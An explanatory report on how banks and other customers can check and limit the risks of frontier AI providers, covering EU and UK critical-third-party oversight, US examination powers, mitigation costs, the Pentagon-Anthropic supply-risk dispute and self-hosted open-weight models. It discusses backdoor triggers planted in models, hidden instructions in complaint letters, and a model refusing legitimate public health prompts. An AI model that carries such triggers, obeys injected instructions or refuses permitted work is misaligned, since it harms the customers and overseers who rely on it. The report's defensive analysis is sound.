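Supervision also avoids much duplicated work. If 1,000 financial firms each sent two auditors to the same provider on the terms used earlier, at 26 auditor days and €39,000 a visit, they would spend 26,000 days and €39 million in total, and none would get more than three days on site. Ten examiners working for half a year would spend about 1,100 days and cost €1.65 million at the same rate. They would have time to repeat the provider's checks and to return later to see whether its engineers had fixed the problems.

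### How the EU chooses suppliers

DORA calls a supplier that comes under direct supervision a critical third party. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that the choice rests on four criteria. Roughly, supervisors ask:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are
- how far those firms use it for critical or important functions
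- how hard it would be to replace

The three European Supervisory Authorities begin with the registers in which each financial firm lists its technology contracts. They then assess the likeliest suppliers together with national supervisors and notify those they consider critical. A notified supplier can object in a reasoned statement before the final decision, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. (ESMA, the securities regulator, is one of the three.)

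The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, including the cloud units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, the data centre company Equinix and consultancies such as Accenture. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Google develops frontier models, but the listed company is its cloud unit, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, so no company is on the list because of the models it develops.

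DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year. The list still had 19 names in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

Timing explains part of the absence, since the authorities used registers they collected in spring 2025, when fewer banks used frontier models for important work. The way banks classify their contracts probably matters too. Suppose 400 banks use the invented bank's provider and 380 of them call the function non-critical. The registers would show the provider supporting critical work at only 20 banks. Even if each bank classified its own use reasonably, the supervisors would underestimate how much the sector depends on the provider.

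Frontier models also look easier to replace than they are. A bank's engineers could switch their software to another company's API within days, but the bank would have to test and approve the new model before any employee used its drafts. Switching might not protect the bank from an outage if both developers run on the same cloud company's machines.

A supplier can also ask to join the list. A developer that wanted banks to use its models for critical work might ask for the same commercial reason that Microsoft accepted the Dutch central bank's audit right in 2012.

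### What EU overseers can do

Each critical third party has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the EBA took this role for all 19. By the end of 2025, the authorities were setting up joint examination teams made up of their own staff and people from national supervisors. The suppliers pay for the work through fees, which began in 2026.

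Suppose the EU designated the bank's provider in 2027. The lead overseer would draft a plan for the year and let the provider comment on it. The examination team could then demand documents, question staff and inspect offices and operations centres, normally after giving reasonable notice. If the team found engineers approving their own requests to open customer prompts, the overseer would have three months after the inspection to issue recommendations. The provider would then have 60 days to accept them or explain why it wouldn't.

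The overseer can impose daily penalties only on a provider that withholds information or obstructs an investigation, not on one that rejects a recommendation. The penalties can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and last at most six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €548,000 a day, or roughly €100 million in all.

Pressure to follow the recommendations comes through the banks. If the provider's explanation for not following them isn't good enough, the overseer publishes that fact. National supervisors tell the affected banks about the risks, and the banks must take them into account. As a last resort, a supervisor can make its banks suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. That would hurt the banks as well as the provider, so supervisors are unlikely to do it over a minor problem.

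Many of the suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. DORA lets overseers inspect premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the country's own authorities don't object. This would matter if a frontier developer signed its contracts through an Irish company but the engineers who understand the deletion program worked in California. The overseer could demand records from the Irish company and question the engineers by video, but it couldn't inspect the California office without the developer's consent.

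### The British regime

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers become critical third parties. Its main criterion, set by section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). A regulator usually starts the process by recommending a supplier. The supplier then has three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within another three, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

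The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data, payments and similar services. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the total to stay small. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine designated companies.

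The Bank of England, its bank-supervising arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the FCA oversee these suppliers jointly. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026). Pinsent Masons says they must also follow six general rules similar to those for financial firms, including acting with integrity and managing risks effectively. The regulators can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. In the worst case, they can stop a supplier from selling services to financial firms.

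In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers under the regime by the end of the year, and said it wasn't clear why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. The Treasury answered that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, replied for the Bank of England that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The evidence in April suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, but Breeden expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

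That was a fair reason to start with the cloud companies. It has weakened since the October survey, which found that third parties supplied over half of British firms' most important AI systems, though these were not only frontier models. The Treasury has met the Committee's request to designate cloud companies, but not its request to designate AI developers. In a July letter to the Committee, quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), the City minister called the designations "an important first step", which leaves open the possibility of designating AI developers later.

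### Where hosted models fit

A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or Gemini through Google's cloud, buys from a company that supervisors already oversee. It is harder to establish whether those supervisors look at the AI service.

The Treasury designates whole companies, as JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation* explains, but the oversight covers only services that matter to the entire financial system. The Treasury tells the supplier which of its services are material. The UK government's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names the four companies but not the services, so a customer can't tell from it whether Bedrock is covered, though the customer could ask Amazon.

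In the EU, the lead overseer focuses on services that support critical or important functions but may look at others where necessary. If most banks using a hosted model classify the function it supports as non-critical, examiners have less reason to start with that model.

Even if supervisors examined Bedrock, they would learn little about how Anthropic trains and tests its models, as with a pooled cloud audit. But they could ask how Amazon checks its own suppliers.

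Designating a cloud company does help customers who buy directly from a developer, because the developer usually runs its models on rented machines. If a supervisor makes Amazon improve its backups, the models that run on Amazon become a little more reliable, even if no financial supervisor has ever inspected their developers.

### The American approach

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when an American bank pays another company for certain services, the bank's federal regulator may examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. The services include preparing statements and notices and other clerical work. Drafting replies to complaints would probably qualify, so if the invented bank were American, its regulator would have a good argument for examining the model provider.

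Regulators have used this power on a cloud company. *Big Tech Regulations* (Ascierto, 2019) reported that the Federal Reserve had formally examined at least one Amazon data centre, in Virginia, focusing on the resilience of its infrastructure and on its backup systems. The industry expected more visits. Such an examination can test whether the service would survive a power failure, but it wouldn't show who had opened a customer's files, because staff can do that remotely.

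American regulators have broad power to examine but offer little guidance on frontier models. Their new guidance on model risk management, issued in April 2026, leaves out generative AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) notes that regulators thought the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

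Both arguments are reasonable, but they leave an American bank open to criticism from its examiner over how it checked a frontier model, with no official text that describes a sufficient check.

### What banks get to see

A bank benefits from an examination even if it never reads the findings, because the supplier may fix the problems found. To use the findings in its own risk assessment, the bank has to know something about them, and the three systems differ a lot in how much a bank can learn.

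| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What banks receive | The risks behind the overseer's recommendations, from their own supervisor | Summaries of the supplier's yearly self-assessment and tests, from the supplier | The main part of the examination report, if they had a contract with the supplier at the time |
| What the public learns | Names of critical third parties, failures to justify rejecting a recommendation, most penalties | Names of critical third parties, any public censure | Usually nothing |

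The American arrangement gives a bank the most information, because the bank reads an examiner's conclusions. The British one gives it something closer to a questionnaire filled in by the provider, although the provider knows that a regulator has read the full version. Suppliers and banks argued about this when the UK regulators wrote their rules. Suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while banks wanted more accountability and information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

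Supervisors have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Attackers who read in a public report that a provider's engineers could approve their own access to prompts would know whom to target. Staff would also be less open with examiners if their answers might appear in a newspaper. But supervisors could still tell customers which services and controls they examined. A bank that knew the examiners had examined only backups would know that it still had to ask about access.

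### Whether customers would relax

Direct supervision of AI companies by the Bank of England may make banks less careful. Most British firms already rely on vendor assurance for the AI they buy, and banks could easily cite the supervision in their risk assessments instead of checking for themselves.

Regulators have tried to stop firms from treating government supervision as a substitute for their own checks. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designating a supplier as critical is not the same as authorising it, and that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures. British rules also forbid a supplier from implying that regulators have endorsed it. EU banks remain just as responsible under DORA. These rules settle who is responsible, but they can't make a busy risk manager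 examine a supplier closely.

Some relaxation would be sensible. If an examiner has spent weeks reviewing a provider's access logs, the bank gains little by sending two auditors to read them for a day. Its auditors' time would be better spent on the bank's own letters, which the provider's supervisors will not review.

### What the examiners would miss

The EU and British regimes both deal with resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running, stays secure and recovers from faults. They cover the bank's question about security, much of its question about data, and its question about continuity as far as outages go. They don't stop a provider from retiring a model or ending a contract.

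Examiners could partly check which model is answering. Under DORA, overseers must look at the quality of a supplier's services as well as their availability, and a fault like the one that sent Claude requests to the wrong servers in 2025 would arguably fall within that. An examination team could also ask for the change records that the bank is unlikely to get by contract. But it would probably use them to check that the provider controls its changes, and might never look at the October update that made one bank's drafts shorter.

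These regimes mostly don't cover how the model behaves. The bank's own supervisor may care about wrong letters, but it would raise the problem with the bank.

Financial supervisors also have few specialists in frontier AI. DORA requires members of the joint examination teams to know about information technology and operational risk, which is enough to check backups and access rights but not to judge whether a provider tested a model properly. Supervisors can get this expertise from outside. The Bank of England works with the UK AI Security Institute on AI agents, as Breeden notes, and a British regulator could choose someone with the right background for a skilled-person review. In both cases, supervisors would draw on the same small group of experts as the AI Office and the developers.

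### What the bank can do now

PwC Legal advises firms to check whether their suppliers are on the EU list. They should look for the exact company name in their contract, because the list contains particular legal entities and a large group may sell through several. The invented bank would not find its provider there.

The bank can still help supervisors notice the provider. Its register entry should describe the service as a frontier model, not just "software", and should name the cloud company it runs on, if known. If the bank later lets the model close complaints on its own, it should reconsider whether the function is still non-critical and update the entry. One entry makes little difference, but the authorities rely on banks' entries for their count.

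The bank should also tell its own supervisor about the October change. Shorter letters aren't a major incident that DORA would require it to report, but the bank can mention them in its regular meetings with the supervisor. If six banks report the same change, the supervisor learns something none of them could have known alone and might ask the provider for an explanation. It doesn't need a designation to ask, as the Dutch central bank's approach to Microsoft showed.

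### Customers outside finance

Hospitals, law firms and manufacturers have no financial supervisor to examine their AI providers. The AI Act applies to all sectors in the EU, but the Commission's powers under it mainly concern the model and the risks it creates, not whether one company's service is reliable.

In October 2026, the UK government also proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions if they refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explained that the clause could apply to a developer if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause, and that regulation already delays access to new models. Smith cited research finding that developers had delayed or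 withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Government inspection might therefore mean that customers wait longer for new models.

Members of Parliament still saw large gaps in British law in November. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. It also noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

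Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry. The article compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could serve customers in every sector, but its independence would depend on who paid for it and who chose its staff, as it does with the accountants who write SOC 2 reports.

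Until something like this exists, other customers benefit from financial supervision only indirectly. If an examiner made the bank's provider stop letting engineers approve their own requests, a hospital using the same service would also be safer, but nobody would tell the hospital what the examiner had found.

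## Deciding what to do about what cannot be checked

By December 2026 the hypothetical bank has tried every available way to check its provider. Suppose the provider allowed an on-site audit in November but limited it to data and security and refused to show records of model changes. The auditors searched for 60 old complaint letters and found none. No pooled audit of the provider exists, and no financial supervisor oversees it directly. The bank now has to decide whether its evidence is good enough, and how to limit the harm where it isn't.

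### The completed file

"Bank" means the bank verified the point itself, "Other" means somebody else verified it, and "Stated" means the bank has only the provider's statement. "Unknown" means the bank got nothing it could use from the route.

| | Contract | On-site audit | Certificates | Pooled audit | Own tests | Outside evaluators | Legal disclosure | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
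| Data handling | Stated | Bank | Other | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated | Unknown |
| Security | Stated | Bank | Other | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated | Unknown |
| Which model is answering | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated | Unknown |
| Testing and behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bank | Other | Stated | Unknown |
| Whether the service will last | Stated | Unknown | Other | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

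Several of these marks are debatable. "Bank" is generous for data handling, because a 1% failure rate could easily produce 60 clean results and the auditors had no way to check whether the provider trains on prompts. The bank's own tests are marked "Unknown" for the model's identity because they detected the October change but the bank still doesn't know what changed. Their "Bank" mark for behaviour covers only complaints like the ones tested.

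The weakest "Other" in the table is the entry for outside evaluators, and a strict risk manager would write "Stated" there, because the provider approved the text. The "Other" for whether the service will last covers only outages.

Using invented figures, these checks cost the bank €86,500 a year. The on-site audit is almost half of that, at €39,000. Four graded test runs cost about €17,500, with staff time at €60 an hour, and an engineer's work on the automatic checks costs €6,000. Lawyers and risk staff cost the other €24,000. If the bank did the on-site audit only every second year, the average would fall to €67,000 a year.

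### Measures that limit the harm

The bank doesn't need to fill all 25 unknown cells, because one good answer per row may be enough. Four gaps matter most: whether copies of letters survive or end up in training data, what changed in October, how the model handles complaints that nobody tested, and whether the service will last. The bank can reduce the damage from each without learning the answer.

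| Measure | Gap it covers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version, with notice of changes | Which model is answering | €19,000 to test and approve one new version |
| Less data in each prompt | Surviving copies, training on prompts | €15,000 for software |
| An employee reads every draft | Untested behaviour | €200,000 at five minutes a letter |
| Limits on what the model may do, and an off switch | Untested behaviour, attacks through the model | €5,000 for a yearly drill |
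| The bank's own logs | Which model is answering, slow decline | €5,000 |
| Tested second provider | Whether the service will last | €24,000 |
| Right to leave early | Whether the service will last, any bad finding | €20,000 in lost discount |

The measures cost €288,000, so the bank spends €374,500 in all, or nearly 19% of its €2 million contract. Most of that is the employees' reading time, which the bank would probably pay for anyway. Without it, the total is €174,500.

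The router, filters and sampling can change while the pinned model identifier stays the same, so the bank should ask for notice of those changes too, and run its test set whenever a notice arrives. The provider won't delay an urgent security fix to give notice, so some notices will come on the day of the change or after it.

Sending less data protects customers whether or not the provider keeps its promises. The bank's software replaces each name and account number with a code before sending the letter to the provider, then puts the real details back into the draft reply. A copy forgotten in an engineer's folder would then show "customer 4417" instead of a name. But a letter about a divorce and a failed bakery in a small town can identify someone without naming them, and the model needs some of those details to write a decent reply.

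Human review covers the most serious gap, but reviewers get used to accepting drafts. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 American banking professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety. The most common answer, at 34%, was automation bias, the tendency to defer to what a computer produces. If a year's drafts include 40 wrong denials, four go out when employees catch 90% of them, and sixteen go out when they catch 60%. The bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, as long as the software stops those from being sent.

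The model should also be unable to send letters, issue refunds or open other systems. Then, if someone hides instructions for the model in a complaint, the worst result is a bad draft. The bank gives up some savings this way, since letting the model send a quarter of its letters unread would save about €50,000 a year.

Logs help with problems that nobody notices at the time. For each letter, the bank should keep the prompt, the draft, the version sent, the model identifier and the time. Meghji argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that the worst case is a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody was monitoring it. The logs are another collection of sensitive letters, so they need their own access rules and deletion date.

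A right to leave is of little use unless the bank has another provider it can switch to. Twice a year, the bank should run its test set through a second provider's model, under a contract it has already signed. It should also tie the right to leave to something it can measure. For example, the bank might be free to leave without penalty if the share of acceptable drafts falls below 88% in two runs in a row, whatever the cause. The provider will object that the bank does the grading, so the two may need to agree on the test set and an independent grader.

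### Whether banks can stop a failing model

Wolters Kluwer also asked banks which part of responding to an AI incident they were least prepared for. Reporting failures to regulators came first with 38%, and protocols for shutting a model down came second with 34%. The American Banker article *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) added the two figures together for its headline. But a bank's weakest area can still be one it handles fairly well, and a bank that chose reporting might also have no way to stop a model. The survey therefore shows that bankers worry about shutdown, but not how many banks could shut a model down.

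Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that banks were more likely than companies in any other industry surveyed to say their AI controls were untested. Grant Thornton sells advice on such controls but has no obvious reason to single out banks.

The invented bank sends about 160 letters each working day, so a fault that takes two weeks to notice reaches 1,600 customers. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that a bank must decide before an incident who may switch off its AI. The switch should be in the bank's own software, so that it works even if the provider can't be reached. Once a year, the bank should turn the model off for a day and have ten employees write the letters.

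### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a far more powerful customer, the Pentagon (which the US administration now calls the Department of War), decided it could not accept the influence a provider kept over the model it supplied. It used versions of Claude that Anthropic had made for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

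The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a short memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. By the hearing in May, the government's lawyer was arguing mainly about trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

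Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Its lawyer said a dissatisfied customer could choose not to buy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Two courts reached opposite results. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on 27 August as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

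On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The California case depended on whether an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

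Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted deception, not restrictions a supplier states openly. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the ruling a troubling precedent for suppliers in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, but the designation was still in effect in mid-November.

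The Pentagon had more assurance than the invented bank will ever get, including a model that could not change after delivery. Its remaining doubt was about what Anthropic would do in future versions, which no audit can settle. Michael feared that the provider might change the model's behaviour partway through the work. That could not happen under the Pentagon's arrangement, but it could happen to the bank, whose provider can adjust a filter at any time.

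The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately after the president's order. Three days after the order, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days. A bank could lose a provider just as suddenly through a political decision or a court order, so it would be better to have an alternative and a list of what depends on the provider ready beforehand.

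### Running a model with downloadable weights

A bank can also download a model and run it on machines it controls, so the letters never go to the developer. The bank can record a hash of the weights file and check the file against it at any time. It sets the filters itself, and nobody else can retire its copy. If it rents the machines, it still has to trust the cloud company.

The bank would know no more than before about how the developer trained the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that did release its data and training code. The bank would still have to test the drafts, and it would have no supplier to claim against if they were wrong.

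The loss of capability is modest. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. By that measure, Kimi matches the best closed models of early September and Ergo those of early June. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months. The bank approved its current model in March, so it might lose nothing by switching. But benchmarks don't measure how well a model handles complaint letters, so the bank should run its test set on Kimi and Ergo before deciding.

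The bank would have to handle security itself. It would need perhaps three engineers, at about €360,000 a year, plus the machines. On the invented figures, that could well be cheaper than the €2 million contract, but a mid-sized bank may struggle to hire and keep the engineers.

Some objections to Chinese models are about data, and these mostly disappear if the bank runs the model itself with no outside connection. The harder objection is that a developer, or a government that can pressure it, could train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests would miss a trigger that the testers never thought to try. In principle the same is true of an American model, so the bank has to decide whom it trusts. A government could also restrict Chinese models after the bank had built its work around one.

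A hidden trigger could do little damage in a model that drafts text for an employee to read, but a great deal in one that writes the bank's software or moves money. A bank that wants to avoid the argument could choose Ergo and accept being another three months behind.

### A small firm and a hospital

A design firm with 12 employees might spend €5,000 a year on the same provider. If it spent the same share of its contract on checking as the bank does, it would have about €215, enough for a few hours of the owner's time but not for an audit. The owner should use those hours to confirm that the firm is on business terms and not a consumer plan, read the clauses on training and deletion, and check that the SOC 2 report covers the product.

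If the firm tests the model on 20 typical tasks and all 20 results are good, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Somebody therefore has to read everything the model produces. The firm should keep clients' secrets out of prompts, save its work outside the provider's service, and open an account with a second provider. Losing access would still disrupt its work for a week, but most small firms can accept that risk.

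A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records has much more at stake and fewer ways to reduce the risk. It can remove names, but the summaries must include the illness, and a rare diagnosis with an age and a town may identify the patient. Like the bank, the hospital needs a signed description of its data that mentions health information before it sends anything. It has audit rights under GDPR, but not the stronger ones under DORA. Running a downloadable model on its own machines is therefore a more serious option for the hospital, if it can find the staff.

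Filters could also interfere with medical work. The California ruling describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had some prompts refused when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A hospital should include infections, poisons and overdoses in its test set, and count refusals as failures.

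A wrong summary could also hide an allergy. The hospital should have a clinician check each summary against the record, plant errors to see how many the clinicians catch, and not use the model for decisions about doses. If tired night-shift staff miss half of the planted errors, the hospital should switch the model off at night.
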